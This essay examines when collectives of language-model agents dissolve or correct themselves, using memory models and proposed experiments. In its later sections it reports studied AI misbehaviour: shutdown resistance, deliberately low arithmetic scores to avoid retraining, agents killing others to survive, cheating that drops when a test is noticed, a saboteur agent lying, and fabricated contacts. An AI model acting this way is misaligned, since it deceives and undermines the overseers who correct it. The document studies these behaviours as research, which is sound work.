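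Tomczyk concedes that the living members of human groups are directly responsible for meeting the conditions of asymmetry and normativity. Groups made only of language models have no living members. If the models have no intrinsic norms, the group cannot inherit any from them, and its norms would have to come from the way its processes sustain one another. But these agents, like people and unlike bees, can read a description of their group's condition and discuss it. An agent might learn that two essential roles are vacant and recruit replacements before the work stops. The group would then have a way of detecting its own decline, although the agent might only be following its prompt.

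## What would count as dissolution for a collective of AI agents?

It can be hard to say what a group of AI agents consists of, and therefore what its end would look like. One example is the AI Village, an experiment that the research group AI Digest started in 2025 with four agents and now runs with 27 for eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and they all share a group chat and online documents (Kozobarich, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*). The collective can't simply be the 27 programs, because the same programs could run without exchanging messages. It also can't be the language models behind them, because those models also serve people outside the Village.

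Najarro and colleagues suggest that an individual made from language models might be distributed across the models' weights (the numbers that training produces), their lasting memory and their tools. The condition of mutual dependence narrows this list. Agents write the records and read them at their next session to learn who is doing what, so the agents and the records sustain each other. The group needs the weights but does nothing to maintain them, so they belong to its environment.

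A collective dissolves when this mutual dependence ends, whether or not the programs still run. It reaches its viability limit earlier, when it can no longer maintain itself against decay, as Barandiaran and Egbert describe for living systems. A group of agents might lose its organisation over weeks while its members keep sending messages.

### Failure, rest, turnover and shutdown

A group can fail badly at its task without dissolving. In 2025, an AI Village agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). The false belief spread because the agents were reading one another's messages, so the group was still connected. A finished project may not show whether the agents still depend on one another, because a single agent given one of the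 Village's goals is typically about as effective as the whole group, according to Tekofsky.

A collective can also survive a period of inactivity, as long as nothing it needs decays in the meantime. The Village stops every night and resumes the next day from its records. Kozobarich also describes less regular pauses. When one agent announced it was finishing for the day, others tended to do the same, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 quit 80 minutes early during a run of broken sessions. The operators eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

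Agents may also be active without forming a group. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns had the same rules, roles and starting resources but used different models. In the GPT-5-mini town, the agents acted but did not coordinate. They cast no votes and declared about one of the 90 possible relationships between members, and all ten died before the run ended. Because these agents had hardly formed a collective, it is doubtful that one dissolved.

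An experiment on handing over work suggests that replacing the members need not end a collective either. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules that an agent could work out over several attempts, or "lives". Either a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything, or eight agents played one life each. When each newcomer received the complete record of earlier lives, the chain did about as well as the single agent. When each received only a 300-character note from its predecessor, all six models learned less. For four of them, the eighth agent reached the level that the single agent had reached after about four lives, and the other two did worse. The drop in learning therefore came from losing the record rather than from changing the agent.

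Roles can also outlast the agents that fill them. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let teams of coding agents turn repeated failures into rules attached to roles, such as a duty to review changes that might break a colleague's code. They then gave some of these rules to new agents with empty memories. The new agents' software scored 25.4 per cent for correct behaviour without the rules, 34.6 per cent with the rules as text, and 41.2 per cent when the system also built them into its operation. But these agents were working on a different product, with none of the old members or code, so it would be odd to say that the old team had survived just because its rules had.

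Shutdown by the operator is a different case. Masumori and colleagues, who run the OpenLife agents, can halt any of them. If they halted all six and kept the files, the group could presumably resume. If they also deleted the files, the group would be gone, but its end would be little evidence about whether it could correct a gradual decline, since deletion would end even a group that could.

### What has to stay within bounds?

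By Ashby's standard, a variable is essential to a collective if a large enough fall in it triggers a decline in the group's organisation. Published studies rarely test this directly, but they show what tends to go wrong when language models work together for a long time.

Loss of shared memory is the strongest candidate for dissolution, because the models retain nothing between sessions and have few other ways to preserve their organisation. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that 14.7 per cent of the problems developers had reported concerned memory or shared state. The most common were lost context (42 reports) and agents having inconsistent views of the same state (36). These figures show that memory often fails, but they don't measure how much of it a group can lose and still recover.

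Liu's experiment shows one way a record loses its value. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70 per cent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, in the worlds where each had lost most. The Village's agents use the method that loses more, condensing their memory files when these get too long and continuing from the condensed version. Still, Liu's chains learned slowly but were not breaking down. With these two models, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next nearly nine times out of ten, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only about one time in seven.

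The number of entries in a record is a poor measure of its condition, because some will be out of date and agents may ignore the rest. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the update. In the hardest tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the system retrieved the correct current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Sharing a record makes the problem worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that stale or corrupt information spreads between agents through a shared store.

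Kozobarich saw much the same in the Village, where agents wrote guides for newcomers without directing anyone to them, and recorded lessons that they later had to rediscover. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents have limited lifespans but their texts remain. As Kozobarich reads the results, these texts supported a collective memory only when later agents read and reworked them. The number of entries that are current and in use is therefore the quantity to watch.

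Memory can also fail without anyone noticing. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of software development by one human and a series of coding-agent sessions. Early on, three sessions in a row proposed building a subsystem that already existed, although each session had the documents describing it. Helwig calls the worst case "silent memory death", in which the memory system breaks down while everyone still trusts it. The project later added a check of the whole system at the start of every session. Over the next two months, 85 of 78,933 automatic operations failed, 84 in the first three weeks. The project involved one line of agents rather than a team, and had no comparison without the checks. But it suggests that memory need not decay if something keeps repairing it, and here the agent did much of the repair itself.

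A role must stay filled only if other members' work depends on it, and a list of job titles does not show whether it does. In *Emergence World*, each agent had a title such as engineer or conflict mediator, but the title did not restrict what the agent could do, so the engineer's death did not necessarily leave any work undone. In *Relic*, a rule can make a change to the shared code wait for a reviewer, so a vacancy in that role could hold up everyone.

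A group also needs working communication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding that roughly one in three failures came from miscoordination, for instance when an agent withheld information or did not ask for clarification. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) calls a gradual breakdown in agents' ability to reach agreement "coordination drift", but the paper is mainly theoretical, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Agents can also communicate a lot without communicating well. The agents in the Gemini town of *Emergence World* talked at length and all survived, but they sustained elaborate stories that did not match the state of their world. Masumori and colleagues found that messages between OpenLife agents could revive one that had become passive, but could also turn into self-reinforcing loops. A better measure than the amount of communication would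 be how often a message leads its recipient to do something the group needs.

Mutual recognition determines whose messages and records count. The OpenLife agents devised a "proof of life" based partly on signatures from established peers, who sign a digital fingerprint of the agent's memory. These signatures are the hardest part to forge. Recognition can also break down. In a Village game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the logs, but by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in them, even though they were intact. This suggests that shared memory depends on recognition as well as storage.

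Declared relationships are a flawed measure of recognition because the total includes every relationship ever declared, so it cannot fall when a member dies or loses the others' trust. In *Emergence World*, agents declared 36 per cent of the possible relationships in the Claude town, where all ten survived, and 38 per cent in a town with mixed models, where only three did.

Budget is the easiest variable to observe. None of the OpenLife agents earned enough to keep running beyond a starting balance of $600, and the researchers then gave them an allowance of $15 a day. The first money an agent earned on its own was $5 from a stranger who bought its book of essays. But money alone doesn't hold a group together. All five towns in *Emergence World* started with the same resources, yet the number of surviving agents ranged from zero to ten per town. Budget therefore resembles the food around the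 protocell more than the substance A inside it.

### A shared record that can run down

The following example is constructed, and its numbers do not describe any real system. Twelve agents depend on a shared record of who is doing what, which methods work and whom to trust. Let x be the number of current entries. Each day, 10 per cent of them go stale. Of the twelve agents, c work on upkeep and the others do something else. Upkeep itself relies on the record, because an agent has to check a doubtful entry against other entries. Together, the c agents restore $cx^2/(x^2+1600)$ entries a day, so the record changes at the rate

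$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{cx^2}{x^2+1600} - 0.1x$$

When the record is very full, each agent doing upkeep restores nearly one entry a day. At x = 40, each restores half an entry a day, and at x = 10, only a seventeenth of an entry.

The record is steady when restoration equals loss. This is true at x = 0, where there is nothing to lose and nothing to work from. For any other level, we can divide both terms by x and rearrange them:

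$$x^2 - 10cx + 1600 = 0, \qquad x = 5c \pm \sqrt{25c^2 - 1600}$$

If all twelve agents work on upkeep, the two solutions are about 15.3 and 104.7. At x = 12, the record loses 1.2 entries a day and regains about 1.0, so it shrinks. At x = 20, it loses 2 and regains 2.4, so it grows. At x = 120, it loses 12 and regains 10.8, so it shrinks. The record therefore settles near 104.7 if it starts anywhere above about 15.3, but below that level it keeps shrinking even with all twelve agents on upkeep.

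When c is below 8, the number under the square root is negative, and the record decays from any level. Suppose that seven agents are on upkeep. To stop the decline at a given x, the group needs

$$c = \frac{x}{10} + \frac{160}{x}$$

This requirement is lowest at x = 40, where it equals 8. Below 40, it rises as the record shrinks. When x is above 40, a value of 8 is still enough to save the record, which then falls only as far as 40.

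| Current entries (x) | Upkeep needed (c) | Smallest increase from c = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 1 |
| 30 | 8.33 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 |
| 15 | 12.17 | No sufficient increase, since there are only twelve agents |

A fraction means an agent spends part of its day on upkeep. The values are minimum thresholds, so a group that wanted to be safe would go slightly above them. The last column is a simple version of the record's normative field. It uses a single lasting change in c, whereas the protocell's field used a rate of increase.

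With c at 7, the record takes about seven weeks to fall from 60 entries to 30, another 19 days to reach 20, and about eight more days to reach 15.3. The decline seems to ease along the way, from about 1.2 entries lost a day at x = 60 to fewer than 0.5 at x = 35. Someone who tracked only this rate would worry less at x = 35, even though the group needs more upkeep to recover by then.

Agents that spend time on upkeep have less time for other work. Kozobarich describes such a trade-off in *TerraLingua*. When the researchers encouraged agents to create more novel texts, the agents produced more but put less effort into gathering resources, and their society became less stable.

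The limits 8 and 15.3 in the example follow from how fast entries go stale and how much upkeep relies on the record. No prompt or program contains them, though an operator may have decided to run twelve agents. If 20 per cent of entries went stale each day, maintaining the record would take at least 16 agents, and these twelve would lose it whatever they did. People chose the conditions that produce such limits, so whether the limits belong to the collective is a separate question.

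The point of no return also depends on the squared term, which makes upkeep drop steeply as the record shrinks. If the agents restored $cx/(x+40)$ entries instead, twelve of them could rebuild the record from any level above zero, and it would settle at 80. Someone studying a real group would have to measure how upkeep changes with the size of the record. Liu's results give some reason to expect a steep drop, because rules that took several lives to work out were hard to recover from a note and a single life, although Liu measured how agents learn rather than how they maintain a record.

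The observer must still justify choosing x. It would be a good choice if removing many entries, while leaving the agents, their budgets and their channels alone, meant that the members' work became uncoordinated and the remaining entries decayed faster than the group could replace them. If the agents could instead rebuild the record in an afternoon from their private memories, the group's organisation would depend mainly on those memories, and x would be a bad choice. Counting entries also treats them all alike, although an entry giving the backup's location may matter more than fifty others. As with the protocell, the observer must also decide what counts as dissolution, in this case the number of entries below which the twelve agents no longer count as one group.

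## What observations would separate self-correction from obedience to operator rules?

Suppose the shared record in the constructed example begins to shrink, more of the twelve agents switch to upkeep, and the record recovers. The agents have protected their group, but at least three explanations fit their behavior.

Agents might repair their group's record because an operator rule tells them to. If the prompt told them to start repairs whenever a status file showed fewer than 40 entries, they would do so whether or not the group needed it. They might also do it out of a habit from training. Language models learn from text by people who care about their teams and fear losing them, so a model may act as though the group's survival mattered to it. The third possibility, and the only one that amounts to adaptivity, is that the group's own condition drives the response. The agents gather information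 about the record, this information changes how much upkeep they do, and the upkeep reverses the decline.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) distinguishes stakes that come from prompts from stakes that come from training. By the paper's definition, an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is under threat. A context-level stake, such as one created by an instruction to win as many points as possible, exists only while the relevant text is in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. An emulated stake persists across conversations because training has encoded it in the model's parameters. For example, developers often fine-tune a model by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and the model may go on acting as though pleasing the user mattered to it after the rewards have stopped.

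Behaviour can come from both the operator's prompt and training. If an operator writes only that the group will dissolve without its record, the operator supplies the fact and training supplies any tendency to act on it. All three explanations can also be true together. A bee may fan because she is hot and still help to regulate the brood nest. Similarly, an emulated stake in orderly records might move each agent to act, while the state of the record determines when the agents act and how much they do. The tests therefore have to show what the behaviour depends on, which may be more than one thing.

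The table gives the prediction of each explanation taken alone.

| Test | Operator rule | Emulated stake | Regulation by the group's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the cue but not the record, and the reverse | Upkeep follows the cue | Upkeep follows whatever sounds threatening | Upkeep follows the record, perhaps after a delay |
| Same record, opposite trends | No difference, unless the rule mentions trends | A difference if the agents read alarming words about the decline | More upkeep when the record is shrinking |
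| Track effort over time | Constant effort, or a jump at a fixed threshold | Effort follows the mood of the conversation and may outlast the danger | Effort grows near the limit and stops after recovery |
| Unforeseen threat | No response, or the wrong one | A familiar remedy, whether or not it helps | Repairs aimed at whatever is harming the group |
| Move the limit | Upkeep stays at the old level | Perhaps more upkeep, but not in step with the need | Upkeep rises and falls with the need |
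| Cut off information about the group | No change, unless the rule uses that information | No change while the survival language remains | Upkeep no longer matches the need |
| Remove or reword survival language | No change if the instruction keeps its meaning | A large change | Little change if the facts are still available |
| Set group benefit against member benefit | Agents protect whatever the rule names | Agents act out self-preservation or self-sacrifice | Agents protect the group's organisation, at some cost to themselves |

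Agents that only obey could pass any one of these tests if the operator gave them a longer rule. But an experimenter can read the operator's prompts and code, unlike the evolutionary history of a bacterium, and can then choose conditions in which the agents' rules give the wrong answer.

### Cue, condition and trend

An experimenter could separate the cue from the condition by changing the status file to show 30 entries while the real record stays at 65. In another run, the experimenter could remove entries until 30 are left while the file still shows 65. Agents that follow the 40-entry rule will repair the healthy record and neglect the depleted one. A self-correcting group should eventually repair the depleted record and leave the healthy one alone, because agents working from a depleted record duplicate one another's work and send requests to the wrong member, whatever the file shows.

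The group may respond slowly, because it may normally rely on the status file. A driver with a stuck fuel gauge can run out of petrol even if they care about keeping the tank filled. So if the false number misleads the group for a day, that is only weak evidence against self-correction. The evidence is much stronger if duplicated work piles up for weeks and no agent compares the file with the record.

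The shared-record example can also test whether agents respond to trends. With 50 entries in the record, nine agents restore about 5.5 entries a day. If 10 per cent of entries go stale each day, the record loses 5 and is growing. If 12 per cent go stale, it loses 6 and is shrinking. The level and the effort are the same in both cases, and only the trend differs. The experimenter would give the agents the counts for the past ten days as plain numbers, without words such as "decline", and see whether they add upkeep only when the record is shrinking. If they do, that would rule out any rule that mentions only a level, but they could still be following an instruction to add an agent whenever the record falls three days in a row.

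Such an instruction is easier to detect in the pattern of effort over a whole episode. Adaptive effort increases as the danger grows and stops when the danger ends, as with the thirsty walker. A threshold rule makes effort jump when the count passes the threshold. An emulated stake might keep the agents busy after the record has recovered, because their alarmed messages are still in the text they read at the start of each session. For this test, the experimenter should count the entries that the agents restore, not the messages they write about restoring them.

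### Moving the limit

A more demanding test is to move the viability limit. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because its reactions speed up and it cannot get rid of waste fast enough. With different reactions, the cell would have a different limit. A cell that always retreated at 55°C would be safe only while its chemistry stayed the same.

In the shared-record example, the limit depends on how fast entries go stale. If a fraction s goes stale each day instead of a tenth, and c agents do upkeep, the record's steady levels x, apart from zero, are the solutions of

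$$x^2 - \frac{c}{s}x + 1600 = 0$$

which exist only if c is at least 80s. At the original 10 per cent, the minimum is eight, so nine agents are enough and the record holds near 65.6 entries.

The experimenter now raises the rate to 12 per cent without announcing it, for example by making the projects described in the entries change more often. The minimum rises to 9.6, so nine agents can no longer maintain the record at any level.

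| Entries going stale each day | Minimum upkeep | Result with nine agents on upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | The record holds near 170.6 |
| 10% | 8 | The record holds near 65.6 |
| 12% | 9.6 | The record collapses |
| 14% | 11.2 | The record collapses |

A group that follows the rule "keep nine agents on upkeep" stays at nine. Its record falls from 65.6 entries to 40 in about 46 days and to 30 after about 79 days. Until then, adding one agent would save the record, because with ten agents on upkeep any record above 30 entries settles near 53.3. Below 30, the group needs more than ten, and at 20 entries, which it reaches after about 100 days, even all twelve are too few. A self-correcting group would move to ten or more before the record fell too far to recover. It would only need to notice that the record was shrinking with nine agents and that adding another helped, not to know the number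 9.6.

The fixed rule of nine is easy to distinguish from self-correction. Suppose the operator's rule instead puts all twelve agents on upkeep whenever the record falls below 25 entries. This works when 10 per cent of entries go stale, because twelve agents can then rebuild any record above 15.3 entries. It also works at 12 per cent, when they can rebuild any record above 20. At 14 per cent, however, they can rebuild only a record above about 27.5, so the rule acts too late and the record keeps shrinking even with all twelve working on it. The experimenter therefore has to raise the limit for recovery above a stored threshold to detect it.

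An emulated stake could also lead a group to increase its upkeep from nine agents to ten, because the agents have learned from accounts of failing projects that a shrinking record is a bad sign. This explanation becomes less likely if the test is repeated at several rates and upkeep tracks the requirement. The tests should include lower rates as well as higher ones. At 5 per cent, five agents would hold the record near 80 entries, so a self-correcting group could release several agents for other work. A trained tendency to worry about loss would give the group no reason to release them.

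### Cutting off the group's information

If a group adjusts its upkeep to its condition, its upkeep should get worse when the agents can no longer tell what that condition is. One way to test this is to swap the reports about the record between two similar groups, so that the reports look normal but don't match the group that receives them. This is better than freezing the reports, which is simpler but may fail because agents notice that the numbers have stopped changing. After the swap, a self-correcting group should do too much upkeep at some times and too little at others, and improve when it gets its own reports back. Agents on a fixed schedule will do as well as before.

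Collectives of language models suit this method because much of the agents' communication is ordinary text. Najarro and colleagues point out that experimenters can read and edit the agents' memory files and rerun an episode with parts removed. Anagnou and Salge suggest reconstructing a deployed group's state from its logs and cutting channels in the replay. A researcher could replay the week before a recovery with and without the reports and compare how many agents turned to upkeep.

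The right channel to block may be difficult to find. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes it regulates. If a collective has such a subsystem, for instance one agent that audits the record, the experimenter knows which channel to block. But agents may also learn about the record through failed requests, complaints in the group chat and their own private notes. If upkeep continues after the audit is blocked, information may still be reaching the group by another route, just as a second receptor can hide the effect of deleting the first.

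### Threats that nobody foresaw

An unforeseen threat tests whether the group can protect itself when no instruction fits. In an experiment with language models, the threat should affect something peculiar to this group, because training text describes remedies for corrupted files, missing backups and most other common failures, including ones the operator didn't foresee. Suppose the agents have invented a private mark for entries that others are waiting for, and a new tool starts removing it. Work will slow down without the mark, and no manual mentions it.

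The agents may use general knowledge to repair the damage and still be self-correcting, since a bacterium also inherits the machinery it uses. The repair counts as self-correction if harm to the group starts and guides it. The experimenter could check this by also causing an equally strange fault in a folder that nobody uses. Agents with a general habit of tidying up would repair both faults, while a self-correcting group should prioritize the one that disrupts its work.

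The test should also not give away the answer. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes an experiment in which a model found notes from an earlier instance that instructed it to leave certain files out of a report and explained why. When the model left them out, the researchers could not tell whether it had a tendency to preserve itself or was following the notes. A note in the shared record warning that the group will die without its marks would spoil the test in the same way.

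The experimenter could use two runs to separate the group's benefit from its members'. In the first, the record deteriorates while every agent's budget is secure and upkeep costs money. In the second, the record stays in good condition while the agents are short of money. Agents that mainly preserve themselves will respond only to the shortage of money.

Even a repair that leaves the member making it worse off is not conclusive evidence of self-correction, because models also learn self-sacrifice from stories. In a simulation by Takata and colleagues, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o could go to a crowded bar, and some "voluntarily exited the bar for the collective good" (quoted by Anagnou and Salge), although no payoff encouraged them to leave. Anagnou and Salge consider this weak evidence of a social stake, because the scenario is a well-known problem in game theory that GPT-4o may have recognised.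 The departures would be evidence of group regulation only if the agents left in response to a condition the group needed to correct, and stopped leaving after the group had corrected it.

### Conventions that groups enforce

A group may also develop customs that no operator wrote, and it is easy to mistake these for norms of self-preservation. Anagnou and Salge define a social norm by how members keep a pattern of behaviour going, not by whether the group needs it. They propose three tests:

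1. **Regularity:** Do the members' choices become more alike?
2. **Social maintenance:** Does the pattern disappear when members can no longer reward or punish one another? A pattern that persists can still count if the same community maintained it earlier.
3. **Multiple equilibria:** Do similar groups in similar conditions settle on different patterns?

Social maintenance requires that members can influence one another, that they have something at stake, and that they can affect one another's stakes. Animals that all drink at the only waterhole in a dry landscape fail this test, because the landscape explains their behaviour. High-speed trading firms put pressure on one another, but they fail the test of multiple equilibria, because every such market moves toward the greatest speed technology allows and none settles at a slower speed.

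The naming game passes all three tests. In the version by Ashery and colleagues, 24 language-model agents meet in random pairs, and each picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its last five interactions. The population comes to share a name, though not the same one in every run. The researchers created the stake by telling the agents to maximise their points, so the game shows that models can sustain a norm, but not what they would pursue without the points. Flint and colleagues found that in a similar game with two words, populations above a certain size always settled on the same word if they reached agreement. A convention that is a norm in a small group can therefore fail the test of multiple equilibria in a large one.

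Conformity in a single model does not pass the test for norms. Zhu and colleagues gave a model questions it could answer correctly on its own, but first showed it a list of participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the majority's answer. The other participants were only lines of text and could not react to the model, so there was no social maintenance. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the model was reproducing a regularity that human communities had maintained. Further tuning to follow instructions reduced the conformity, sharply in the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models, which suggests that the conformity came from the earlier training on text.

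Comparing versions of the same model could therefore also help explain the shared-record results. If upkeep in response to a decline depends strongly on how developers fine-tuned the model, an emulated stake probably contributes to that upkeep.

A convention can pass all three tests while harming the group. Suppose agents start deleting entries that nobody has opened recently and ignoring any member who keeps them. One group deletes entries after five days and another after twenty. If members lose the means to punish one another, the custom disappears. The custom is a social norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition. But if it removes a further 2 per cent of useful entries each day, it has the same effect as raising staleness from 10 to 12 per cent, and a group with nine agents on upkeep will lose its record by enforcing it. Anagnou and Salge cite Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment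 can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences.

A custom can also protect a group and still fail the tests. At 14 per cent staleness, a group of twelve agents survives only if all of them do upkeep. Every surviving group would therefore settle on the same arrangement, which would fail the test of multiple equilibria because no other arrangement works. The tests are useful for finding out whether a collective makes and enforces its own customs, but they don't measure whether those customs protect it.

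### Agents that have read about death

Unlike a bacterium, a language model has learned from many stories in which characters struggle to stay alive, so it may continue such a story when a prompt mentions death. In the simulation that Masumori and Ikegami (2025) describe in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, calling the scenario a game reduced GPT-4o's attacks on another agent from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent, apparently from five trials in six to one in six. This suggests that wording strongly affects the model's behaviour, but the word "game" may also have implied that nothing real was at stake.

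*Why did my model do that?* reports that changing the prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's motives, but that it can be hard to determine what such a change alters. For the shared record, a careful rewording would remove words like "die" and "survive" but keep the facts, such as that the record has 30 current entries and is losing more than it gains. A group that responds to its condition should then do about as much upkeep as before.

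Evidence from inside the models might help. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a self-preservation "persona vector", a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. If upkeep rose and fell with this pattern while the record stayed the same, an emulated stake would be the likely cause of the upkeep. If the pattern became active only when the record was in danger, it might be part of how the group regulates itself.

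Because several influences may be at work, it makes sense to vary them all and estimate each one's share. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this for actions that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. They varied 12 features of the situation independently, including whether the AI was under threat, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. A similar experiment on the shared record could estimate the probability p that an agent does upkeep on a given day:

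$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(\text{record}) + c_2(\text{cue}) + c_3(\text{wording}) + c_4(\text{budget})$$

The baseline is b, and each other term measures the effect of one factor. A large effect suggests an operator rule if it comes from the cue, an emulated stake if it comes from the wording, and self-preservation if it comes from the agent's own budget. Regulation requires that the record still have an effect when the other factors vary. The equation uses odds because equal rises in percentage points can be very different proportional changes. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent multiplies the odds by about five, but a rise from 50 to 54 per cent multiplies them by less than 1.2.

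In Järviniemi and colleagues' study, features that should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals explained about as much of the behaviour as other features, such as instructions to consult humans. Threats to the AI were not among the four factors with the largest effects. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, acknowledges that there is less evidence about why these features have these effects.

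Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against circular analysis, where researchers adjust an experiment until they see the behaviour they are looking for and then use the same experiment to explain it. Suppose that groups rescue their record in 20 per cent of runs whatever the prompt, and a researcher tries 20 prompts in ten runs each. The most successful prompt will probably show four or five rescues by chance. If the researcher then removes the threat and sees only two rescues, the threat will seem to have mattered when it did not. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested changes to their experiments on randomly chosen combinations of factors, not only on the combination most likely to produce the behaviour.

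A model may also recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), telling agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change how well they handled warnings and restrictions. Telling them what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted their performance in opposite directions. A group may therefore rescue its record because it guesses that the researchers hope it will.

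Newer models may be more sensitive even to a mention of testing. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's hardly changed. The result is tentative, as peralice notes, and comes from one environment. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity showed a link between awareness of a test and a concrete choice, but Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour. One precaution when testing a collective is to vary the apparent purpose of the experiment and check whether upkeep still follows the record.

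What the agents write about the group can also mislead. Anagnou and Salge point out that an agent may respond to a punishment by apologising and promising to change, then behave as before. Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated versions of the situation, the model frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Likewise, agents might discuss the danger to their record at length without restoring any entries, or restore entries routinely without mentioning survival.

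### Why disobedience is a poor test

A group's defiance of its operator does not by itself show that the group has norms of its own, because agents can disobey for reasons unrelated to preserving themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* adapted an experiment from Palisade Research. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut it down. It asked for the problem immediately in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. It did so in 84 per cent when the prompt included an instruction to allow a shutdown, and in all of them when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. With that clarification, it still complied every time when it was also told that a newer model would replace it. Without the clarified instructions, it also complied every time if the shutdown came after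 it had finished the problems.

Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions, though it did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. Some resistance remained after Palisade tried to clarify the prompt. One reader objected that the model might still have reasoned that staying on was useful, but given clear instructions more weight. Even if so, the model resisted to keep working on the maths problems, not to maintain any organisation of its own.

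Apparent self-preservation can be an attempt to obey. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 read that scoring above 50 per cent in arithmetic would prevent its deployment and lead to training that removed some of its abilities. It scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs, although it could get nearly every question right. Its written reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. The researchers tried two ways of making the user's intention clearer, and the rate of low scores fell to 6.5 per cent with one and 4.2 per cent with the other, close to the model's ordinary error rate.

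Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity doesn't require disobedience either. An office worker who follows every instruction still sweats when the room is too hot. Similarly, a collective could do all the work its operator requests, divide its upkeep sensibly and accept shutdown. It would be adaptive toward the decay of its record but not toward shutdown, which the definition allows. If nine agents were no longer enough, the group might ask the operator for permission to assign a tenth. It would have detected the problem and acted on it without breaking a rule, although the correction would depend on the operator's answer.

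A conflict with the operator can also hide self-correction. Suppose the operator orders exactly nine agents to do upkeep, staleness rises to 12 per cent, and the group stays at nine. The group may not have noticed the rise, or it may have noticed and obeyed anyway. The experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by letting the agents decide how many of them do upkeep, so they can respond to rising staleness without disobeying.

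## What have experiments with AI agents shown?

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have run all of these tests on one collective. Several have run parts of them, usually by making agents use up resources to stay active or by giving a group a shared resource that can run out. The simplest experiments concern the survival of individual agents, and they show that it takes little for a model to act as though it had something to lose.

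### Life and death on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid. The design follows Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple creatures that compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gains 50 from a food source. The researchers gave the agents no goal, but told them in the prompt that if their energy dropped below zero, "you die and are removed from the world". They also listed reproducing, sharing energy, and killing other agents to take their energy among the possible actions.

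Agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to when food was plentiful and attacks and sharing were switched off. Their number grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few died. Producing each offspring used 150 units of the parent's energy, and some parents saved well beyond that before reproducing. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an intrinsic drive. But they tested only one model, because growing populations were expensive to run, and they did not compare it with agents choosing at random from the same actions, which would also produce some offspring.

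In a harsher experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Each could last about 20 steps by staying still, or roughly twice that by killing its neighbour. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials. There were probably six trials per model, so GPT-4o's rate comes from about five attacks.

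When the scenario was called a game, GPT-4o attacked far less often and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking altogether, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still had an attack rate of 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami think the drop in GPT-4o's attacks suggests that its aggression was more than game-playing, but the drop is equally consistent with an emulated stake.

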